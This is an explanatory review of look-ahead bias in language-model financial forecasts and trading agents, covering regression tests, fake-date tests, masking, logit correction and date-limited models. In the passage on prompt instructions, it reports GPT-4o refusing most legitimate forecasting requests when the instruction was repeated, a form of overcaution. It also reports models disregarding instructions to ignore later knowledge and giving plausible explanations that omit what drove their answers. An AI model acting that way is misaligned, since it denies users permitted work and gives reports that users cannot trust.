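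Suppose the expected return was 1% and the actual return was 5%, a surprise of 4 points. Without recall, the forecast is 1% and the error is 4 points. With γ = 0.5 and L = 1, the forecast is 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 3%, and the error is only 2 points. Recall halves every error, and variance depends on squared errors, so the measured error variance is a quarter of its true value. In general, it is the true value multiplied by (1 − γL)². If γ is still 0.5 but L is only 0.2, the factor is 0.81, and the backtest looks slightly too good. If γ and L are both 1, the forecast is perfect.

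Nobody can observe γ directly. The researchers look for its effect by fitting a regression across all the headlines:

return = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (LAP × forecast) + error

The coefficient β₁ measures how much higher the return is after a more favourable forecast when LAP is zero. The coefficient on the interaction term (LAP multiplied by the forecast), β₃, measures how much stronger the link between forecast and return becomes as LAP rises. If the model does not use what it recalls, its forecasts should be no better on company-days with high LAP, and β₃ should be zero. A positive β₃ suggests that recalled outcomes are affecting the forecasts. The test shows whether γ is above zero but does not estimate its size.

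### Results for share prices

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from January 2012 to December 2023. Llama rated each headline good, neutral or bad, much as ChatGPT did in Lopez-Lira and Tang's study. Without accounting for LAP, they found that a one-step improvement in the rating was associated with a 0.21% higher return the next day.

With LAP in the regression, the same improvement was associated with a return 0.14% higher when LAP was zero and 0.30% higher when LAP was 1. Each one-standard-deviation increase in LAP (about 0.42) added 0.067 percentage points, or 32% of the original 0.21%. The interaction's t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) was 3.64, and values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

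Average LAP over these years was 0.41, so the regression gives an average effect of 0.14 + 0.16 × 0.41, which is the original 0.21%. On a literal reading, about a third of that effect was connected with recall. The split is rough because it assumes that the effect of LAP is linear and due entirely to recall.

To check whether LAP was just another measure of the model's confidence, the researchers also controlled for the probability that the model gave its chosen rating when it read the headline. Ratings with a higher probability predicted returns better, but the LAP interaction was almost unchanged.

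In 2024, after the cutoff, the interaction was no longer significant (t-statistic 1.06). The researchers expected this if recall had caused the interaction, but the evidence is limited because LAP was below 0.0001 on every company-day that year, which left the regression almost no variation to measure.

The result is clearer for the ratings themselves, where a one-step improvement in 2024 was associated with a 0.44% higher return, about twice the effect in the earlier years. The model could not have recalled those returns, so it must have drawn useful information from the headlines. That one year, with 7,568 headlines, may have been unusually favourable, but the result does not fit the view that recall produced most of the earlier accuracy.

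### How the test can go wrong

A positive β₃ could have other causes. The mathematical result holds only if LAP is unrelated to the size of surprises and to how much the news reveals about returns. But LAP was highest in 2020, when prices swung sharply and a headline may have moved them more than usual. Famous companies also get more coverage, which raises LAP, and their headlines may differ in other ways. The regressions control for each company's and each day's average return, but not for days on which all news had a larger effect. The 2024 check was meant to address fame too, since companies stay famous after a model's training ends. But LAP barely varied in that check, so it could not have detected an effect of fame.

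The test can also miss recall. Its proof requires the link between forecast and return to strengthen steadily as LAP rises, but this does not follow from the two equations. Suppose γ is 0.5 and surprises have 100 times the variance of true expectations, which is plausible for daily returns. The slope linking the forecast to the return is then 1 when LAP is 0, 4.8 when LAP is 0.1 and 2.0 when LAP is 1. If most company-days had LAP between 0.1 and 1, β₃ would be negative even though every forecast contained recalled information.

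The slope falls because a forecast that contains a lot of recalled surprise also varies much more, so each extra point of forecast goes with less extra return. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* treats the steady increase as a condition that users should check by estimating the slope separately for low, middle and high LAP. A positive result that passes this check is good evidence of look-ahead bias, but a result of zero does not show that a backtest is free of it.

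### Weaker results for capital spending

The second application used the first 1,000 words of companies' calls with analysts to predict their capital spending (spending on things like buildings and equipment) two quarters later. It covered 106,994 company-quarters from 2006 to 2020. Llama scored each transcript from −1, for a significant expected cut in spending, to 1, for a significant expected increase. A score one unit higher was associated with capital spending 0.55 percentage points higher as a share of the company's assets.

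The model rarely recalled these outcomes. Average LAP was 0.028, and only about 2% of company-quarters had LAP above 0.5. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the effect of the score by 0.065 points, or about 12%. The t-statistic was 2.01, just above the usual threshold for significance. For calls whose outcomes fell in 2024, the score still predicted spending, but its interaction with LAP was not significant.

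One result for 2024 is a problem for the method. LAP averaged about two ten-millionths in that sample, yet the small differences between P(up) and P(down) still predicted capital spending, with a t-statistic of 2.98. The model cannot have recalled those quarters. The sample was too short to control for each company's usual spending, so the researchers compared companies within the same industry, and the answers may have reflected general knowledge of which companies tend to invest heavily. If so, asking about a company name and a date can measure more than the model's recall of that date.

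### Words that did not exist yet

Sarkar and Vafa, in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, check a model's answers for things nobody could have predicted. They gave a model companies' 2019 calls with analysts and asked which risks each company would face in 2020. *DatedGPT*, by Yan and Tang, reports that 6.8% of the answers contained "COVID-19", a term that did not exist in 2019. "Pandemic" and "supply chain" also appeared significantly more often in answers about 2020 than in answers about 2019. Sarkar and Vafa also found look-ahead bias when a model predicted election winners from candidates' biographies.

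This evidence needs no regression, because a model could not infer the name of a disease that had not yet appeared from a 2019 call. The 6.8% figure probably understates the share of answers that recall affected, since a model can leave out the term and still favour the risks that the pandemic made important. The extra mentions of supply chains suggest that this happened. The method also works only when an event introduces a new term, and few of the events that move one company's shares do. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that such cases cannot show the full extent of the problem.

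### The same figures with a false date

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) developed a method in *Fake Date Tests* that works for any period. They gave a model the US interest rate, GDP growth and inflation as of, for example, 15 May 2005, and asked it to forecast one of the three a year ahead. They then repeated the request with the same figures dated early 2030. In both versions, they told the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except the figures supplied. A model that obeyed would have the same information both times, so its forecasts should not differ.

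They repeated this for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, with 100 forecasts for each version. They used three open models from Chinese developers (Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1). All three models failed for all three economic variables. The largest differences were around the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and the pandemic in 2020.

The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, growth of 0.8% and inflation of 3.7%. Under the real date, the models mostly interpreted these as the start of a recession, and their forecasts were lower. Under the false date, they gave more weight to the risk of rising inflation. DeepSeek's explanations for the real date often did not mention the crisis and seemed to be sound reasoning from the figures. But its forecasts changed with the date, so they were probably based on more than the figures. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence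 that a model is not using recall.

Failing this test does not prove that a model used the outcome it was asked to forecast. When Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the answers, they found almost no references to events after the forecast date. The models mostly drew on the three years between the date in the instruction and the forecast date. A real analyst in November 2008 also knew about the financial crisis. The test clearly shows that the models did not follow the instruction, but it is weaker evidence that they used information from 2009. They may still have done so, because a model's explanation can omit some of what influenced its answer.

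The date might also affect a forecast for reasons unrelated to recall. To check this, the researchers set the limit in the instruction to August 2025 and compared forecasts for different future dates up to 2035. The forecasts varied somewhat, and some of Qwen3's changed with the season, but in most cases the variation was much smaller than the difference between real and false dates. A model could also pass the test while using later information, if it used that information in both versions and gave matching forecasts.

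### Detecting the training text

Another approach, called membership inference, tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Most methods use the probabilities the model gives to the words of the text, which are usually higher if the model was trained on it. One common method, Min-K%, looks only at the least probable words, such as an exact price or date, because those are hard to predict without having seen the text.

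Early versions of the LAP test used this approach, defining LAP as the estimated likelihood that a prompt had appeared in the training data, according to a conference abstract for *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026). The June version replaced that estimate with the direct question about a company and a date.

Current detectors are not very accurate at telling whether a model trained on a given text. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on the OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public. The best reached an AUC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a text from the training data than to one from outside it. When the two groups of texts also differed in other ways, the AUC of some detectors shifted by up to 0.42, so a detector may respond to the kind of text rather than to whether the model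 trained on it.

In finance, *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found an even weaker signal. The researchers scored 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies with seven models whose cutoffs ranged from October 2019 to March 2024. For a given date, some of the models had been trained on text from that period and others had not, and the raw scores separated the two groups with an AUC of up to 0.99. But scores also differ from one model to another regardless of the text's date. After the researchers put each model's scores on a common scale, the AUC fell to between 0.487 and 0.537, about the same as guessing, so the raw scores had mostly reflected which model produced them.

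One of the researchers' own measures appeared perfect, with an AUC of 1.000, because of circular reasoning. It used the distance between a prompt's date and the model's cutoff, and the researchers had defined a prompt as "in the training data" if its date came before the cutoff.

The same team reported in March 2026 that filtering out suspect forecasts raised a portfolio's Sharpe ratio by 49%, to 4.11. They later withdrew the claim. They had charged trading costs to the comparison strategies but not to their own. They had also treated trading dates about three weeks apart as consecutive days, and this second error inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. After the corrections, no filter did better than using all the models together, and dropping the weakest model worked better than any filter.

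Even an accurate detector would only partly solve the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that a model can know what happened after an event without having trained on the text in the prompt. For example, a detector might correctly classify the Kodak headline as missing from the training data, but the model could still have learned about the 318% rise from one of the many later articles about it.

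## Ways to keep recalled outcomes out of a forecast

No detector reliably identifies forecasts that rest on recall, so researchers have tried to keep recalled outcomes out of forecasts. They can tell the model to ignore later events, mask details that identify the company or the date, correct the model's word scores while it answers, or use a model trained only on text from before a cutoff date. Instructions and masking can be used with any chatbot, but correction requires access to the model's internal scores, and a date-limited model has to be trained from scratch.

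### Telling the model to ignore later events

The simplest method is to tell the model in the prompt to ignore data after a given date, but this did not appear to stop GPT-4o from using outcomes it recalled. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told it to use nothing from after December 2010 and asked for US GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023. Its answers fell on the correct side of 2.5% growth for 97.6% of the quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% of the later ones, and its average error was smaller for the later quarters.

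That result depends on where the instruction was placed. Chatbot software sends a model a system message, where the developer sets its general behaviour, and a user message containing the question. GPT-4o scored 98.0% when only the system message contained the instruction. When both messages contained it, GPT-4o refused to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters, and 69% of its other 13 answers were on the right side. Nearly all its errors were now overestimates. An economist in 2010 who expected growth to return to its old rate would have made the same mistake, but it is impossible to tell from the output whether the model forgot anything.

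The three researchers contrast the 98.0% with the 40% that GPT-4o scored after its real training cutoff. That score comes from the same six quarters as before, but six forecasts can't give a score of 40%, so it is probably two out of five. With so few quarters, GPT-4o's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The sample is still enough to rule out 98%, because a forecaster that accurate would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of getting three of five quarters wrong.

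Another test used daily stock prices, which give a much larger sample, and instructed GPT-4o to use only knowledge available up to the day before the one in question. On dates before the model's real cutoff, its average error for the S&P 500 was 0.81% with the instruction and 0.61% without it. On dates after the cutoff, the error was 17.2%. The share of days on which it got the direction right fell from 81% to 70% with the instruction, but most of the recall remained. *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* also tests telling a model to ignore later knowledge, and Ren and colleagues report that this did not help.

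*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports better results when the model writes two sentences before it answers. The first restates its pretended cutoff, and the second gives relevant facts with their years. None of the test questions were financial. Those closest to a market forecast were questions where a later event affects the answer without being mentioned. On these, GPT-4o gave the answer that fitted the pretended date 51% of the time with a plain instruction and 66% with the two added sentences. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share rose from 39% to 59%.

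Asking GPT-4o to think step by step had the opposite effect on these questions, lowering its score to 25%. Asai and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning leads the model to recall events from after the pretended date. If so, the problem may be worse for the many current models that reason at length by default.

They also built a test from 900 historical events that Llama could date correctly. They told it to pretend its knowledge ended in the year of the event or up to nine years earlier, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. The share of correct answers rose from 72% to 90%. However, the correct answer was always "no", so a model that had only become more likely to say no would also have scored higher. Better prompts clearly reduce the use of later knowledge, at almost no cost, but they still fail often, and someone running a backtest would not know on which dates.

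### Masking names, dates and numbers

Masking removes the cues that trigger recall. The simplest version replaces names, dates and figures with placeholders, so that "Apple" becomes "ORG_1". Engelberg and co-authors developed a more thorough version called entity neutering, in which one language model masks the text and another tries to name the company. If the second model succeeds, the first rewords the text to remove identifying phrases, and the cycle repeats.

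A seminar abstract published by the Universidad de Chile reports tests on more than 500,000 financial news articles that were neutered, meaning edited to hide the company's identity. ChatGPT and other models then identified the company no more often than chance. When they failed to identify it, sentiment ratings of the original and neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same procedure on the opening remarks that chief executives made on calls with analysts, and GPT-4o could often still identify the company. One text, with every name, place, date and number removed, mentioned production bottlenecks, a retail division, a large contract order and a change in the tax laws. GPT-4o correctly attributed it to the furniture company Ethan Allen in the first quarter of 2018. The table shows how often it identified the company in calls and headlines from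 before its cutoff.

| Masked text | Companies | Company identified |
|---|---|---|
| Opening remarks on a call | Apple, Meta, Microsoft | 100% |
| Opening remarks on a call | Alphabet, Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon | 85% to 94% |
| Opening remarks on a call | Large / medium / small | 66% / 41% / 31% |
| Ten or more headlines from one month | The seven companies above | 70% |
| A single headline | Largest tenth of companies | 7.5% |
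| A single headline | Smallest tenth of companies | 0.6% |

Text length explains much of the difference between these results and Engelberg's. A long text contains many clues that together fit only one company, while a masked headline about quarterly earnings could be about any of hundreds. GPT-4o's 7.5% on single headlines overstates how well it identified companies from the text, because always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0%.

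GPT-4o was much worse at identifying dates. It placed 93% of Apple's calls in the right quarter, but only 8% of large companies' calls. A model needs both the company and the date to recall a particular day's return, so it may recognise the company without recalling the outcome. Over longer horizons, a rough date can be enough. A model that recognises Nvidia in about 2016 can recall that the shares later rose enormously without identifying the exact day.

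The strength of the model that checks the masking also matters. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) neutered full call transcripts, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini named the company in only 9.0% of them, against 66.9% after simple masking. Their main sample is calls held after the model's training cutoff. A researcher who checks masked text with a weaker model than the one making the forecast may therefore pass texts that the forecasting model would recognise.

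### When masking improves a forecast

Masking can also raise returns on past data, even though it is meant to remove an unfair advantage. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 rate headlines as published and again with the company's name and main products replaced by a nonsense word. They simulated trading on the ratings, as Lopez-Lira and Tang had done. For dates before the model's cutoff of September 2021, trading on Reuters headlines earned 13.8 basis points a day with masking and 10.7 without. For headlines collected from the web, the figures were 31.0 with masking and 25.1 without, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

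Glasserman and Lin describe a distraction effect, in which a model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the news. One headline reported that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 rated the news bad for Allergan when the headline included the company's name and good when it did not. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5 may well have recalled the deal's collapse, which was the wrong outcome for a one-day forecast.

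This is compatible with GPT-4o's ability to recognise companies, because a model can recognise a company without knowing anything useful about its shares on a given day. Glasserman and Lin used short headlines and an older model, which probably recalled few daily returns. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama 3.3 benefited from recall on headlines, so masking should have lowered its results. In Glasserman and Lin's data from after the model's training cutoff, where recall cannot help, trading on masked headlines earned about twice as much as trading on the originals in the Reuters sample and less in the web sample. Neither difference was clearly significant over the 314 trading days.

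### What masking takes out

Masking also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company that announces 10,000 job cuts, which suggests deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but may be a sign of discipline at a profitable technology company. With the name and the number masked, the sentence is the same in both cases.

One test of how much information masking removes used 2,488 calls held after the model's cutoff, so recall could not explain the results. GPT-4o-mini scored how likely each company was to suffer a credit-rating downgrade in the next twelve months. When the model read the original text, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a downgrade probability 6.1 percentage points higher. The difference fell to 4.9 points after neutering and 4.7 after simple masking. Once the regression included the score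 from the original text, the masked scores added no detectable information. Most of the lost information was in numbers and the names of companies and people.

Nearly 60% of the loss came from passages that the model cited in both versions but judged differently once they were masked. The rest arose because masking removed evidence or led the model to cite a different passage. Original headlines also predicted returns better than masked ones in this study, the reverse of Glasserman and Lin's main finding. The study's newer models may make better use of company information learned in training.

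These results complicate the usual check for recall, which compares a backtest on original text with one on masked text. If the masked version does worse, the researcher may conclude that masking removed look-ahead bias when it only removed useful facts. Engelberg and co-authors treat the difference as an upper limit on the bias. That is safe only if masking doesn't also improve the forecast in some other way, as it can through the distraction effect. Repeating the comparison on dates after the cutoff, where recall can't explain any difference, gives a better idea of how much of the original difference is due to recall.

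Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tried replacing each headline with one masked sentence about its likely effect on the company. GPT-4o then forecast the day's direction correctly 51% to 58% of the time for the seven technology companies. It still named Apple from 46% of the sentences about Apple, but it also did so from 39% of those dated after its training cutoff, so much of this probably came from general clues or a tendency to guess Apple. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) proposes filling the gaps with similar details from a different text instead of placeholders. The text then reads naturally, but the model might recall what happened to the company those details came from.

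### Correcting the answer as the model writes it

Before a language model writes each word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and higher scores become higher probabilities. Some researchers adjust these scores, without changing the model's weights, to remove the contribution of knowledge from after the forecast date.

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, do this with two small helper models. They train one further on the information to forget, such as text from after 2010, and the other on the information to keep. At each word, the method computes:

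corrected score = large model's score + α × (keep model's score − forget model's score)

If the two helpers score a word equally, the large model's score for it doesn't change. If the forget model scores "bankruptcy" much higher than the keep model does, the correction lowers the large model's score for that word by an amount that α controls. A second variant bans the words on which the helpers differ most.

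Merchant and Levy tested the method on Gemma 3, an open Google model with 27 billion weights, using helper models with 4 billion weights each. The helpers add about 30% to the computation for each word, far less than retraining the large model would take. Merchant and Levy chose company takeovers that Gemma had memorised, tried to remove half of them, and then asked Gemma to suggest takeover targets. It reproduced significantly fewer of the deals they had tried to remove, and scored almost as well as before on a general knowledge test.

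However, neither of their financial tests was a backtest. In one, the model had to forget half of the takeovers, but that half was not chosen by date. In the other, the method made Gemma rely less on airlines' performance in 2014 to 2016 and more on 2022 to 2024, whereas a backtest would need it to ignore the later years. The method also requires collecting text that covers what the model should forget, which is hard when that is everything after a given day. Differences in formatting can also make it fail. If the large model is about to write a company's name after "1." and a helper model is about to write a ticker symbol, the difference between the helpers is noise.

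FinCAD, a method by Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, needs no helper models. It runs the same model twice, once on the full prompt with market data and once on a prompt that contains only the company, the date and an instruction to recall what happened. Then it pushes the answer away from memory:

corrected score = score with data + α × (score with data − score from memory)

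Li and colleagues search automatically for the recall instruction that best gets each model to name the direction of past share moves. They then set α separately for each company and date. To do this, they prompt the model to complete a sentence such as "After this date, the stock went" and measure how strongly its output favours "up" or "down". α rises when this confidence is higher than usual for that company. If the confidence is the same on every date, the method treats it as a general view of the company and corrects little.

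The size of α can change the model's decision. In an invented example, a model scores "buy" at 2.0 and "sell" at 1.5 when it sees the data, and 3.0 and 0.5 from memory alone. If α is 0.1, the corrected scores are 1.9 and 1.6, and the model still buys. If α is 1, they are 1.0 and 2.5, and it sells, although a model without any memory might have read the same data as a reason to buy. The correction can therefore remove too much or too little, and no one knows the right amount.

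Li and colleagues simulated trading in Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Netflix and Amazon from 2010 to 2020, using five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Correcting for recalled outcomes reduced returns by 45% on average for Qwen2.5-14B and 19% for Phi-4, and by 67% for the most affected model. Trading Nvidia, Qwen turned $100,000 into $1.09 million without the correction and $237,000 with it.

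The size of these cuts is weak evidence of how much recall there was. Anyone who bought and held Nvidia would have ended with $1.38 million, and uncorrected Qwen earned less than a buy-and-hold investor on each of the five shares. The simulated account could only buy shares or hold cash, so any change that made the model buy less of a rising share would have reduced its return.

Results for 2025 are more useful because that year came after the models' cutoffs, so a good correction should change nothing. The method changed none of the five large companies' results with Phi-4 and two of them with Qwen. However, with both models it moved the results for one medium-sized and one small company by 10% to 16%, even though the models had no 2025 outcomes to recall.

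The same researchers ranked eleven models by their Sharpe ratios when trading a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and compared the ranking for 2010 to 2020 with the one for 2025. The average correlation between the two was 0.78 without any remedy, 0.85 with FinCAD, 0.55 with masking, and 0.48 with a strong instruction to ignore the future. This is the best evidence for FinCAD, but it covers one test year, and the improvement disappears if Qwen2.5-14B is left out.

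FinCAD roughly doubles the computation for each word. On general tests, four of the five models lost less than two points on average, but DeepSeek-7B lost 21 points on school mathematics. The method needs the model's score for every possible next word, so it does not work through services that return only text. The tests used price summaries and no news, so FinCAD's effect on a model that reads headlines is unknown.

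### Models trained only on earlier text

A model trained only on text published before a cutoff date cannot recall outcomes from after that date. He and co-authors trained separate versions of ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT for each year, using text published by then. DatedGPT, by Yan, Tang and colleagues, is a family of twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Kelly and co-authors built a similar "point-in-time" series with 4 billion weights, compared with DatedGPT's 1.3 billion.

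The DatedGPT researchers sorted web pages by the date an archive copied them. A page copied in 2015 may date from the 1990s, but it cannot contain news from 2016. Training each model on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) took the equivalent of about 2,000 hours on a single A100 chip.

After this training, a model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers usually fix that with example questions and answers, but modern examples would reintroduce modern knowledge. Yan, Tang and colleagues therefore had a recent model write about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's web pages, using only words from the source page and a fixed list of connecting words. A program rejected any pair that used other words. A recent model also chose the pages, so some hindsight could have affected the selection, but not the facts in the answers.

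Each model family rated 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 in two ways, so that comparing the results would measure look-ahead bias. In the clean test, the model trained through the previous year rated each year's headlines. In the other, the 2024 model rated all of them. The table gives the increase in the next day's return, in basis points, associated with a rating one standard deviation more favourable, and the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that traded on the ratings.

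| Model | Clean test | 2024 model on all years |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 (Sharpe 3.20) | 33.0 (Sharpe 3.65) |
| Kelly and co-authors, before instruction training | 29.6 (Sharpe 3.37) | 32.7 (Sharpe 3.52) |
| Kelly and co-authors, after instruction training | 5.9 (Sharpe 0.86) | 9.7 (Sharpe 1.46) |

DatedGPT-instruct kept 86% of its apparent predictive power when it could not have seen the outcomes, so most of its ability to predict from headlines came from reading them rather than recalling what happened next. Ren and colleagues report that ChronoBERT also showed only modest look-ahead bias when it predicted next-day returns from news.

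Yan, Tang and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for DatedGPT-instruct, which measures how much the next day's return rises with the gap between the 2024 model's rating and the clean model's. The premium is not the amount by which recall inflated the result. The gap would help to predict returns even without recall, because two imperfect models make different mistakes on the same headline and a second rating adds information. Comparing two clean models in the same way would show how much of the 26.4 points is due to this effect. The direct difference, 4.7 basis points, is the safer estimate of the inflation from recall.

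### Why weak models confuse the comparison

The small difference between clean and contaminated results comes from comparing models of the same size and design. Comparisons with ordinary models are harder to interpret. Ren and colleagues report that ChronoGPT-Instruct had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. Its ratio was 62% of the first and 54% of the second, and Ren and colleagues conclude that at least this share of the predictability was genuine.

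The genuine share is a minimum because the unrestricted models may have greater skill as well as recall. For example, if a stronger model without recall would have reached a Sharpe ratio of 1.2, then recall accounts for 0.33 of the 0.58 gap to the model at 1.53, and the genuine share is 78%. The three Sharpe ratios alone are not enough to separate the effects of skill and recall.

Yan and Tang found that models' ability varies widely apart from recall. Among unrestricted models rating the same headlines, the effect ranged from 13.4 basis points for the chat version of Llama 2 7B to 35.3 for the version without chat training. That spread is several times the difference look-ahead made within the DatedGPT family. ChronoGPT-Instruct, the weakest of the three instruction-trained families on general tests, had an effect of only 5.8 basis points in the clean test.

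Date-limited models are small because few academic groups can afford large ones and because less text survives from earlier years. On a standard four-option multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, DatedGPT scored 23% to 26%, about the same as guessing. It could still rate headlines well because that task is simple. Small models also have less room to store past outcomes, so a much larger model may have more look-ahead bias than the modest amount found in these families. The 4-billion-weight series gained slightly less from later training than DatedGPT, but this range of sizes is too narrow to show whether bias grows with model size.

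### Choosing a remedy for a task

Future-invariant tasks, such as extracting names or reported figures, need no protection against recall. For rating single headlines, a date-limited model is the best choice because it excludes recall by design and its weakness matters least for this task. Masking is a reasonable second choice if the companies are not famous and the researcher also measures how much masking hurts performance on headlines from after the cutoff.

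Recalled outcomes are harder to keep out of forecasts based on long documents such as earnings calls. Models can still identify large companies from masked calls, and DatedGPT can take in only 2,048 tokens at once, while the average call in Wu and colleagues' sample had 9,539. Companies hold calls every quarter, however, so a test on calls held after a model's training cutoff soon has thousands of observations and avoids the problem altogether.

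Economic forecasts have no such supply of new data. Masking the date does little when the model can work out the year from the figures, as GPT-5.5 did for nearly every undated snapshot in Jia's test. For past periods, the only way to rule out recall is then to use a model trained on earlier data alone, even if it forecasts poorly.

Correction at answer time is most useful as a stress test for open models. If a strategy's profit disappears under a mild correction, there is reason to suspect it came from recall, but a profit that survives may still depend on recall. Instructions to ignore recalled outcomes are easy to add to the prompt and worth including, but a backtest that relies on them alone is no more trustworthy than one without them.

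Trading agents can use the fewest of these methods, because most run on commercial models that don't provide full word scores, the agents have to know which shares they are buying, and current date-limited models are too weak to run them. The practical choice is to test them on dates after the model's training cutoff.

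## How trading agents perform after their training cutoff

A trading agent works in a loop, so it can pick up later information in more places than a model that rates single headlines. In the agent Yu, Li and You (2025) built for *LiveTradeBench*, the model answers each prompt with the percentage of the account to put into each asset. The software makes the trades needed to reach that mix in a simulated account, then adds the new holdings to the next prompt, along with new prices, news and a memory of earlier decisions. Some other agents also write a short lesson after a gain or loss and read it before later trades.

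In a backtest, information from the future can reach a trading agent in three ways. The model may have learned the outcome in training. The agent may retrieve documents published after the simulated date, which can happen when a news database has imprecise timestamps, as Nguyen and Pham (2026) note in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*. The agent's stored memory may also contain later information. If a researcher runs an agent through 2023, changes its prompt and restarts it from January without clearing its notes, the agent reads lessons from trades it made later in the year during the first run.

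Testing a trading agent on dates after its training cutoff prevents it only from recalling outcomes it learned in training. If the researcher replays those dates from an archive, later documents and old notes can still reveal the outcomes. A live test prevents all three kinds of leakage because the outcome does not exist yet when the agent decides.

### The same agents before and after the cutoff

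In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five published trading agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents) on periods before and after their model's training cutoff. All five ran on GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded the shares of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, from April to September 2021 and from July to December 2024. The researchers chose these periods because the market rose by similar amounts in each, 13.79% and 13.35%.

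All five agents did much worse in 2024 than in 2021. Their Sharpe ratios fell by 51% (QuantAgent) to 62% (FinCon), and their total returns by 50% (TradingAgents) to 72% (FinMem). Every agent kept more than a third of its Sharpe ratio, so Li, Zeng and colleagues overstate their result when they write that the returns "evaporate" after the cutoff.

Although the market returned the same in both periods, different shares may have led the rise, and a trend-following agent would have done better in the half-year with steadier trends. If the 2021 test used a later list of the index's members, it also favoured companies that had since done well. Over half a year, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.4 (roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of years), so one agent's fall from 2.0 to 0.9 could easily be chance. Agreement among the five agents is weaker evidence than it seems, because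 they shared a model, a set of shares and the same months.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that a fall in performance after a model's training cutoff is not enough to show memorization. A stronger test would run two models with different cutoffs on data from before and after both cutoffs. If recall caused the fall, each model's performance would drop at its own cutoff. The errors of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek changed at their respective cutoffs in the comparison with human forecasters on Metaculus.

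*Profit Mirage* contains other evidence of recall. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about share prices and market events between January 2022 and June 2023, and their average scores on the four types of question ranged from 85% to 93%. The researchers then altered the agents' inputs at 300 moments in the same period, 30 for each of ten large companies. They removed key events, replaced price histories with averages or random paths, and changed financial ratios. Between 69% (TradingAgents) and 82% (FinMem) of the agents' predictions stayed the same. An agent that recalls the outcome could ignore false inputs, but so could an agent that favours buying Nvidia whatever its inputs. Repeating the test on dates after October 2023 would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

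In the last experiment, the researchers further trained two small open models on data about the 30 Dow Jones companies from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for the Qwen model and from 55% to 77% for the Llama model. On data the models had not seen, accuracy fell by about a fifth. The test period stayed the same, so the extra training must have caused the gain. But such concentrated training probably makes a model memorize outcomes more strongly than ordinary training does, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about GPT-4o.

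Together, these results make it likely that some of the agents' 2021 profits came from recall, but the fall of between 51% and 62% does not measure how much.

### Longer tests on more companies

The stocks and months that developers choose can also make an agent's published results look too good. The first published results covered three stocks over three months for TradingAgents, five over six months for FinMem, six over six months for FinAgent and eight over eight months for FinCon. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduced FINSABER, a system for testing whether such results last.

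The agents were first rerun on shares and dates that their developers had used, from October 2022 to April 2023. The table shows FinMem's total returns, with trading commissions included in the reruns.

| Share | Buying and holding | FinMem as first reported | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o-mini | FinMem rerun with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −20.5% | 61.8% | 19.9% | 5.3% |
| Netflix | 43.1% | 36.4% | 32.5% | 16.2% |
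| Amazon | −13.3% | 4.9% | 2.8% | −20.1% |
| Microsoft | 21.2% | 23.3% | −7.1% | 12.8% |

Both reruns beat holding Tesla, but neither beat holding Netflix or Microsoft. ARIMA, a standard statistical forecasting method, earned 44.8% on Microsoft. The results were also sensitive to test conditions. Nguyen and Pham point out that FinMem's reported 23% gain on Microsoft became a 22% loss when Li, Kim and colleagues tested a slightly different period and included trading costs.

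The researchers then tested these four shares over a longer period, from 2004 to 2024, starting later for shares with a shorter history. The agents earned more than a buy-and-hold investor only on Tesla, where FinAgent made 59.8% a year, FinMem 42.2% and the investor 37.8%. Even on Tesla, a simple trend-following rule had a higher Sharpe ratio than either agent.

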